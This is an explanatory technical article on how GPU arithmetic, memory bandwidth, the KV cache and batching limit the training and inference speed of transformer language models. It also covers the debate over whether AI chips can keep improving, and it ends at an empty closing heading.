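# Hardware and transformer limits on AI scaling

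## How chips, memory and transformers set the speed of AI

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one small piece at a time by multiplying and adding billions of numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers have improved these models largely by using more computation. How much they can use depends on the chips that do the arithmetic, the memory that supplies them with data, and the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models.

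A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

### What a GPU does

Most of this arithmetic happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first developed to draw images for video games. An ordinary processor (a CPU) works through a few complicated streams of instructions very quickly, while a GPU does thousands of simple operations at once. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, released in 2022, has 132 processing units that work independently, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which trains and hosts open models. Each unit contains Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers together. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips serve the same purpose with different layouts.

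Those blocks are pieces of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To compute one entry of the product of two matrices, a chip takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies their entries pair by pair and adds up the results. No entry of the product depends on any other, so thousands of circuits can compute entries at the same time.

Matrix multiplication also suits chips because its arithmetic grows faster than the data the chip must move. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations, but the chip moves only about 3n² numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the data by four, so larger matrices let a chip do more arithmetic for each number it moves. In *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*,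 Jacob Austin and colleagues call this property "extremely unusual" among algorithms. They think it largely explains why AI models consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

Fetching the numbers is the harder part. Fast memory takes up a lot of chip area per byte, so only a little of it fits next to the arithmetic circuits, and the bulk of the data has to sit further away. The software company Modular lists the levels for the H100 in Modular's *GPU memory hierarchy*:

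| Level | Size | Approximate speed | Delay in clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 KB per processing unit | fastest | 1 |
| Shared memory and L1 cache | 256 KB per processing unit | 20 TB/s | 20–30 |
| L2 cache | 50 MB for the whole chip | 12 TB/s | 200 |
| Main memory (HBM) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 or more |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor. A moderately sized language model takes up 26 GB, about 500 times what the L2 cache holds, so the chip has to store it in HBM and read it into the processor piece by piece. The speed of that transfer is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from or write to its memory.

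The H100 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. It fetches and computes simultaneously, so the slower of the two sets the total time, as NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains. Which is slower depends on how many operations a job needs per byte, a ratio engineers call arithmetic intensity.

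Newer chips have raised both figures. NVIDIA's specifications for a site with 40,000 of its current Rubin GPUs work out to roughly 300 GB of memory, 20 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 4,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per chip. Each chip can therefore still do about 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory.

### One token's path through a transformer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. As an example, we can follow the last token of "The capital of Peru is" through LLaMA 2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023 whose dimensions are public. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

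The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a table with one row for each. It copies the row for "is", a list of 5,120 numbers called the token's embedding. At this point the list is the same for every "is" in every sentence. The list then passes through 40 layers with the same structure, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

Attention brings in the context. The layer multiplies the list for "is" by three matrices to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Every earlier token has gone through the same multiplications and has a key and a value of its own. The layer compares the query of "is" with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and summing, which gives a score. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these to average the values. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, with q for the query, k for keys and v for values:

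weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ (weight of token i) × vᵢ

If "Peru" and "capital" get high weights, information from those words goes into the list for "is". Each layer of LLaMA 2-13B does this 40 times in parallel, in units called heads, which can pick up different relations between words. A fourth matrix combines the heads' results. Attention is the only step that passes information between tokens, and in it each token uses only itself and the tokens before it.

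The feed-forward step handles each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers to 2.7 times its length, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the list again. The feed-forward layers contain 8.5 billion of the model's 13 billion adjustable numbers, while attention accounts for 4.2 billion and the vocabulary tables for 0.3 billion. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the list into 32,000 scores, one for each token that could come next. The program turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, ideally "Lima", and appends it to the text before starting again.

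Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and runs only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion, called the active parameters, for any given token. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires, but all 671 billion still have to fit in memory.

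### Training, inference and the KV cache

The adjustable numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and training sets their values. The training program runs existing text through the model, measures how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and works backwards through the layers to compute how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error. It nudges all the parameters accordingly and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model with its parameters fixed.

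Training needs far more memory than inference, because the program must keep intermediate results for the backward pass. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model by Austin and colleagues, estimates that training a 13-billion-parameter model might take 40 GB for the parameters, 100 GB for the optimizer state that guides their updates, and around 2.5 TB for intermediate results. At inference, the parameters take 26 GB at two bytes each, and the intermediate results take a negligible amount.

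Inference has two stages, prefill and decode, which use the hardware very differently. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as similar to training, because the whole prompt is available from the start and the chip can process all its tokens in parallel. During decode, the model has to write the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it.

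A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change once computed. During decode, the program saves them in the KV cache, and the attention step rereads the cache for each new token. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. For writing n tokens, the cache reduces the growth of feed-forward work from n² to n and of attention work from n³ to n².

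The price is memory. For every token, LLaMA 2-13B stores a key and a value in each of 40 layers, for each of 40 heads, with 128 numbers apiece at two bytes per number:

2 × 40 × 40 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.8 MB per token

In LLaMA 2, a text of 8,192 tokens needs a 6.7 GB cache, and four such texts take up more memory than the model itself. LLaMA 2 is an unfavorable case, because later Llama models shrink the cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values.

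During prefill, the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every token in the prompt. During decode for a single user, it fetches all the active parameters, plus the KV cache, to produce one token. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), this decode step performs only about two operations per byte of weights, so most of the arithmetic circuits in a data-center GPU sit idle.

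### Two rules of thumb

Two formulas give the approximate amount of computation, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text:

training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter for each token. The research group EleutherAI gives the same split.

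Hugging Face used the training rule to plan SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters and about 11 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Hugging Face's team assumed that each H100 would deliver 216 trillion FLOP/s, a little over a fifth of its peak. At that rate, the team needed 379 GPUs to finish in four weeks, and it secured 384. *SmolLM3* reports that the run took 24 days, which implies that each chip averaged about 250 trillion FLOP/s, only about a quarter of its peak even in a well-run project.

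Writing one token with the same model takes 2 × 3 billion = 6 billion FLOP, so a 500-token answer takes 3 trillion. An H100 at full speed could do that in three milliseconds, but the answer takes longer in practice because the chip spends most of decode waiting for data from memory.

Both rules are approximations that leave out the comparison of queries with keys, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. For a large model whose token lists have about 8,000 entries, this comparison requires more arithmetic than the rest of training only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. For a mixture of experts, N means the active parameters. 6ND covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from existing text. Study cards for a Dwarkesh Podcast episode (2026) give a model's total computation as the sum of pretraining, reinforcement learning (further training in which the model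 practises tasks and gets feedback) and inference.

### Limits on a device, a training run and the world's supply

People who argue that AI is running out of hardware can mean very different things.

A single device is limited by its maximum arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, as Austin and colleagues explain in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Any of these can be the bottleneck. SmolLM3 fits easily on one H100, but DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per parameter, needs nine just to hold its weights, however little arithmetic it has to do.

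A training run spreads its work across hundreds or thousands of devices, which must keep exchanging results over links slower than each device's own memory. In Hugging Face's cluster, an H100 could read its own memory at 3,350 GB/s, exchange data with GPUs in the same machine at 900 GB/s and reach other machines at about 50 GB/s. Communication therefore limits how many chips a company can usefully put to work on one model. If it takes up a tenth of every training step and the team cannot shorten it, no number of extra GPUs will make the run more than ten times faster.

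Almost all advanced AI chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 and describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint on supply at that time.

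These limits change at different speeds and have different remedies. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold per year since 2015. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold per year, because factories have also been producing more chips. But a new factory doesn't help someone whose graphics card has too little memory for the model.

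People disagree about whether the limits are near, partly because they look at different trends. Ma and Patterson note that the bandwidth of NVIDIA's GPUs rose only 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their speed on 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold. They also note that memory chips now take more than ten years to quadruple in density, up from three to six years. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar is still doubling about every two and a half years, although one source of those gains, the switch to shorter number formats, has little or no room left.

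## Why memory bandwidth limits the speed of text generation

Engineers estimate how fast a program can run on a chip with the roofline model, in which the minimum run time is the longer of the arithmetic time and the data-movement time:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its bandwidth gives the arithmetic intensity at which a program spends equal time on arithmetic and on moving data. Chowdhury (2026) calculates in *I/O for LLM Inference* that this is about 295 operations per byte for an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. Programs below that value are bandwidth-bound, so faster arithmetic circuits would not speed them up, while programs above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory. The name "roofline" comes from the graph of attainable speed against intensity, which rises in a straight line and then goes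 flat.

Prefill has an intensity above this value, and decode has an intensity below it. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token, which is one operation per byte for each token processed. Prefill of a 2,048-token prompt uses every fetched parameter 2,048 times, so its intensity is about 2,048 operations per byte. Decode for a single user uses each fetched parameter once, so its intensity is about 1, which is about 300 times too low to keep an H100's arithmetic circuits busy.

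*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares two older language models to show how memory bandwidth limits generation speed. BERT-Base processes all its tokens at once, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. The models have nearly the same dimensions and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer on the same processor because it had to move far more data.

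### One user and 70 billion parameters

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 140 GB. To write one token for one user, the hardware has to read all of it:

140 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 42 ms per token, or 24 tokens per second

The arithmetic for that token, 140 billion operations, would take an H100 only 0.14 ms, so its arithmetic circuits would be busy about 0.3% of the time.

An H100 holds only 80 GB, so the model needs at least two, and the speed depends on how the operator splits the model between them. If each GPU holds half of every matrix, both can read their 70 GB at the same time. The minimum time per token falls to 21 ms, plus the time the GPUs need to combine their partial results in every layer. If one GPU holds the first half of the layers and the other holds the second half, the token passes through them in turn. With a single user, each GPU waits while the other reads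 its 70 GB, so the minimum stays at 42 ms.

Two H100s with every matrix split between them can process a 2,048-token prompt in about 0.15 seconds at peak speed, not counting the comparisons between tokens. Generating 2,048 tokens takes them at least 43 seconds.

Long texts slow decode further, because the chip also has to reread the KV cache for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that Llama 3 8B, whose parameters take up 16 GB, needs 17.2 GB of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens. At that length, an H100 moves about twice as many bytes per token as at the start, and the minimum time per token rises from about 5 ms to 10 ms.

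### What batching changes

Companies that serve many users get around much of this problem by batching, which means processing several requests together. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch. With B requests, W bytes of parameters and K bytes of cache per request, the minimum time for one decode step, which gives every user one token, is:

step time ≥ (W + B × K) ÷ memory bandwidth

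All the users share W, but each request adds its own K. If the cache is small, a second user costs almost nothing.

When Llama 3 70B runs on two H100s, the parameters leave about 10 GB free on each GPU. Chowdhury puts the cache for a 4,000-token text at 1.3 GB, so there is room for about 14 requests of that length. Serving all 14 at once instead of one lengthens the minimum step from 21 ms to 24 ms and raises the total output from about 47 to 590 tokens per second. The size of the memory then prevents any further increase, even though the GPUs' arithmetic circuits are still more than 90% idle.

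In practice, throughput grows a little more slowly than batch size. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 and increased the batch from one request to four. Each step took 25% longer, so the GPU generated 3.2 times as many tokens per second.

Larger batches also make each user wait longer, so a quoted speed means little without the number of simultaneous users. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarizes results for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, published on November 23, 2026 by MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks. With 5 simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 per user. Nine out of ten users saw their first token within 0.2 seconds in the small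 batch and within 9.2 seconds in the large one.

Patel and Singh point out that batching does not raise the arithmetic intensity of attention. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch increases the bytes read and the operations performed by the same proportion.

### A trillion-parameter model on a 72-GPU rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this reasoning to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. The model runs on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs that can together do 720,000 trillion FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and move 576 TB/s from memory. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

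**Prefill.** The rack needs about 1 ms of arithmetic for each user's prompt. Most of this comes from the active parameters:

2 × 32 billion × 8,000 ÷ 720,000 trillion ≈ 0.7 ms

Attention accounts for the rest. Reading the parameters takes 0.9 ms, once for the whole batch, and writing each user's cache adds 0.0005 ms. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 ms and the data movement about 1 ms, so prefill is compute-bound.

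During decode, the rack has to read the parameters again for each of the 1,000 tokens in the answer, which takes 868 ms in total. It reads almost all 500 GB each time because different users' tokens need different experts, and a batch of more than about 100 users uses nearly every expert. Rereading the cache adds 0.5 ms per user for the whole answer.

Epoch AI puts the arithmetic in decode at 0.3 ms per user in its derivation but 0.5 ms in its totals. The lower figure looks right, because the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens takes 0.09 ms for the active parameters and about 0.19 ms for attention, or 0.28 ms in total, given Kimi's 61 layers, 64 heads and compressed cache entries of 512 numbers. With either figure, the arithmetic for each user takes no longer than rereading that user's cache, so memory bandwidth limits decode speed at every batch size.

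Prefill therefore leaves the memory mostly idle, and decode leaves the arithmetic circuits mostly idle. Chunked prefill puts both to use. The server cuts new prompts into pieces and processes a piece alongside each decode step, so that the chip does the arithmetic for incoming prompts while it fetches data for the answers already in progress. In the ideal case, a full cycle for B users takes the longer of two totals:

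arithmetic: 1.0B + 0.3B = 1.3B ms

data movement: 869 + 0.5B ms

The totals are equal at about 1,090 users. If the arithmetic in decode takes 0.5 ms, they are equal at 869 users, the figure Epoch AI reports. The table uses the lower value and assumes that every part of the rack runs at its peak speed.

| Users | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
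|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 650 | 1,119 | 447,000 | 890 |
| 1,090 | 1,417 | 1,414 | 769,000 | 710 |
| 2,000 | 2,600 | 1,869 | 769,000 | 385 |

Up to the crossover, adding users raises total output because they share the same read of the model's weights from memory. Past it, total output stays flat and each user gets a smaller share. The rack has enough memory for these users. Kimi compresses its cache to about 0.3 GB per user at this length, so 1,090 users take up roughly 0.3 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB.

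Longer prompts lower the crossover. Attention compares every token in a prompt with the tokens before it, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the cache grows only in proportion to the length. Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 users for prompts of 25,000 tokens. The same formulas give roughly 180 with the lower estimate for decode.

These crossovers assume that the rack processes every prompt from scratch. A coding agent sends many requests in a row, each repeating most of the earlier text, and a server that has kept the cache can skip the repeated part. This removes much of the arithmetic but none of the cache reads during decode, so memory bandwidth should remain the limit up to much larger batch sizes.

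### Why real systems run slower than the limit

The roofline gives a minimum time, and real systems take longer. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, on NVIDIA GPUs. The runs come from InferenceX, a public collection of measurements by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. On average, the formulas predicted speeds five times too high, though the error was smaller in the runs with the highest output.

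Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to the data: arithmetic at 65% of its peak speed, memory bandwidth at 30% of its peak, and an extra 5 ms per token regardless of the batch size. The 30% is hard to interpret because it also reflects the time the GPUs spend sending results to one another, which the formulas leave out. With these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole rack fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Both figures include the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together.

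The corrections affect the crossover even more. If memory reaches only 30% of its specification and arithmetic reaches 65%, the simple formulas put the crossover at about 8,700 users, or 4,500 with the higher figure for decode. The 870 users in Epoch AI's example are therefore a poor guide to how many requests an operator should batch on a real rack. The extra 5 ms also limits a server that writes one token per step to at most 200 tokens per second for each user, however fast its memory is.

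Chen studied the shortfall at the other extreme, a single user on a single GPU, as in a robot or a car. The study measured decode for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, at text lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. For each of 44 combinations, Chen calculated the time the GPU would need to read the parameters and the cache at its full rated bandwidth, and divided that by the time it really took. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B with a text of 2,048 tokens were:

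| GPU | Rated bandwidth | Time per token | Share of rated bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 63 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 25 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 24 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 17 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was less than four times as fast. The A100 has more than twice the bandwidth of the L40S but was barely faster. The difference between the two fastest GPUs is less certain, because in ten later sessions the H100 averaged 14.8 ms, which corresponds to about 31% of its rated bandwidth, the same share as the A100.

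Chen suspected that the computer's CPU was causing a delay. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to start each one. Starting a kernel takes about as long on a fast GPU as on a slow one, so it takes up a larger share of the total time on a fast GPU. To test this explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole series once and replays it with a single command. Chen decided beforehand to reject the explanation if the speed-up was less than 1.15 times on the H100 or more than 1.15 times on the L4. The speed-up was 1.26 times on the H100 and 1.03 times on the L4.

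The test confirms that the delay is real, but the delay explains only part of the shortfall. With CUDA Graphs, the H100 still took 11.8 ms per token, while reading the data at full bandwidth would have taken 4.6 ms, so it achieved 39% of its rated bandwidth.

Some of the remaining loss probably comes from work that is too small to fill a large chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) timed the matrix multiplications of a small Llama model with a batch of 32 requests. The cheaper L40S matched or beat the H100 on four of the five types, because each of those split into too few pieces to occupy all of the H100's processing units. The experiment used 32-bit arithmetic, so the exact results do not apply to 16-bit arithmetic.

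Latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, adds to the problem. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, while latency has not improved. Better software can recover some of the lost speed. SemiAnalysis describes TileRT, which merges the whole decode step into one continuously running kernel that overlaps arithmetic, memory reads and communication. On a server with NVIDIA B200 GPUs, TileRT generated up to 500 tokens per second for each user with a 744-billion-parameter model, a speed-up of about three times.

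On slower chips, memory bandwidth explains the speed of text generation well. When Chen stored Qwen's parameters in about 4 bits instead of 16, generation on the L4 should have become almost four times faster, and with software tuned for that chip it became 3.6 times faster. Two other 4-bit programs gained only 5% and 38%, because storing smaller parameters did not reduce their memory traffic.

### Whether memory is falling further behind

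In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee argued that if processors and memory both improve exponentially, but processors improve at a higher rate, memory must eventually limit the speed of most programs. They called this the memory wall, now the usual name for the problem. Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against two decades of server hardware and found that peak arithmetic speed had grown about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold, and the speed of links between chips 30-fold.

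NVIDIA's recent data-center chips follow this pattern less closely. The figures below come from Chowdhury for the first three chips and from NVIDIA for Rubin.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |

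The gap doubled between the V100 and the H100 and has narrowed since. Growth over two years compares with the historical rates as follows:

| | Server hardware over two decades | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0× | 2.0× at 16 bits, 3.0× at 8 bits |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Links between chips | 1.4× | 1.8× |

Memory has therefore been catching up with 16-bit arithmetic. But NVIDIA has put more of its effort into arithmetic on shorter numbers, which companies now use widely for inference. Shorter numbers also mean fewer bytes to fetch, so the fairest comparison is the number of tokens for which a chip must use each parameter it fetches to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. This number is about 295 for the H100 at either 16 or 8 bits. For Rubin it is about 210 at 16 bits but 460 at 8 or 4 bits. Operators who use the short formats need larger batches than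 before to get the full benefit of the chip.

Memory bandwidth has also proved hard to deliver. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA promised 22 TB/s per GPU when it launched Rubin in January 2026. By early November, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, NVIDIA had lowered that figure to 19.2 TB/s and cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, but left the arithmetic speed unchanged. At the original bandwidth, Rubin would have needed about 400 tokens per parameter at 8 or 4 bits instead of 460.

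Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to decode speed, so Epoch AI now also rates chips for inference by their memory and interconnect, using an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

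## How much better AI chips can still get

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that GPUs had almost stopped improving and that AI would soon stop benefiting from more hardware. Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, disagreed publicly the same month.

### The argument that GPUs have peaked

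In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers argues that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance it travels. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but data still has to travel from where the chip stores it to where the chip uses it. An H100's L2 cache uses the same kind of circuit as its L1 cache, but it responds much more slowly because it is larger and further from where the data is used. Dettmers thinks a company could easily build a chip that does 10 million trillion FLOP/s, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

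Energy figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) support him on this point. One 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, while fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as roughly 500 operations. Sending it across the chip uses as much energy as about 60 operations.

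Dettmers then claims that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, HBM, circuits that copy blocks of data without occupying the arithmetic units, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. From his research on short number formats, he concludes that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He still expects gains from better design of whole racks, but only until 2026 or 2027.

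Finally, Dettmers argued that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. As long as GPUs also improved exponentially, companies could pay for it with roughly linear growth in spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it became physically infeasible.

### How much of a chip goes unused

Fu replied that AI companies use only a small part of what their chips can do. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimated that leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 achieve about 20% of peak FLOP/s, and inference often less than 10%.

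The 20% figure depends on which peak is used for comparison. According to the forum commentator Vladimir Nesov, Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU when it trained Llama 4 Behemoth with 8-bit numbers. That is 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak but 39% of its 16-bit peak. Per GPU, this is over 50% more arithmetic per second than in SmolLM3's training, which averaged about a quarter of the 16-bit peak.

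Perfect software could make such a run at most five times faster, and real software would gain less because chips have to wait for one another's results. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold per year since 2020. Using all the idle training capacity Fu describes would therefore cover about one year of growth, and companies can make this gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

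In inference, the arithmetic circuits are underused mostly because of the memory limit, so the share of memory bandwidth in use is a better measure of how much speed software can recover. Chen measured this share at 27% to 39% for a single user on an H100, which leaves room for a speed-up of about three times.

Recovering this speed takes skilled programmers, but their work is getting easier. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling*, Fu argued that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming work.

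### What a dollar of chips buys

Dettmers claims that performance per cost peaked around 2018 but offers no measurements, and Epoch AI's data contradict the claim. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. For chips sold since 2023, it estimates growth of 49% per year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

The second estimate multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets no extra credit. Some of NVIDIA's chips compare as follows, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1:

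| Chip | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 0.06 |
| A100 (2020) | 0.65 |
| H100 (2022) | 0.80 at its 2023 price, 1.00 at its 2025 price |
| GB200 (2024) | 1.76 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.33 |

Performance per dollar rose about tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100 and 3.6-fold in the next five. Growth has slowed from roughly 80% to 30% per year, so Dettmers is right that the largest jump is in the past. Much of that jump came from Tensor Cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. But he was writing after a nearly flat period, from 2023 to mid-2024, when performance per dollar rose only 6% per year. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

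These figures are based on peak speed, so they are a poor guide to how fast a chip generates text. They also reflect profit margins. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the same scale, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include a high margin. Competition could therefore lower the price of computation even if chips stopped improving.

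Dettmers's claim about spending has better support. If training computation grows fivefold per year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold per year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold per year. Companies have thus been paying exponentially rising costs for years, and better chips have contributed only about a quarter of the growth in computation on a logarithmic scale. If chips stopped improving, the same growth in budgets would still increase training computation 3.4-fold per year, so how long scaling can continue depends much more on budgets than on chip improvements.

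### Transistors, packages, number formats and power

A new GPU can be faster because it has better circuits, more silicon or more power, or because it uses fewer bits per number. The table shows these factors separately for three generations, with speeds in trillion FLOP/s. The H100's die, a single piece of silicon, is already about as large as chip-printing machines allow.

| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
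|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies per GPU | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Power | 0.7 kW | about 1 kW | about 1.8 kW |
| 16-bit speed | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 16-bit speed per die | 989 | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit speed per watt | 2.8 | 4.5 | 9.7 |

Rubin's power figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, and its speeds come from NVIDIA. In the table, the B200's 8-bit speed is assumed to be twice its 16-bit speed.

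Almost all of the B200's gain over the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic came from putting two dies in one package, since each die was only 14% faster than an H100. Rubin's dies are about twice as fast as the H100's, due to transistors, circuit design and the extra power together.

Rubin reaches 35,000 trillion FLOP/s with the 4-bit numbers that NVIDIA offers for training. This is almost 18 times the H100's speed in its own shortest floating-point format, and it breaks down roughly as follows:

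2 (dies) × 2 (speed of each die) × 4.4 (number formats) ≈ 18

Shorter numbers therefore contributed more than the other two combined. On Rubin, going from 16 to 8 bits makes arithmetic more than four times as fast, when it usually only doubles the speed, and going from 8 to 4 bits doubles the speed again. A developer who trains in 16 bits gets only four times the speed of the H100 and uses about 2.6 times the power.

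In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measured 36% annual growth in performance at a fixed 16-bit precision. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per GPU grew about 42% per year, so chips have kept to the trend, but with twice the silicon and far more power.

The same split appears in energy efficiency. Epoch AI finds that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. Between the H100 and Rubin, efficiency rose about 36% per year at 8 bits but only 12% at 16 bits. From the B200 to Rubin, it did not rise at all at 16 bits.

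Smaller number formats can add little more speed, as both Dettmers and Epoch AI point out, since going from 4 bits to 2 would at best double it once more. Transistors are shrinking slowly. In an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. Packages can still grow, and Wccftech reported early plans for NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin Ultra, to have four full-size dies. Adding dies makes each GPU faster but doesn't necessarily improve performance per dollar or per watt.

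### Models lag behind chips

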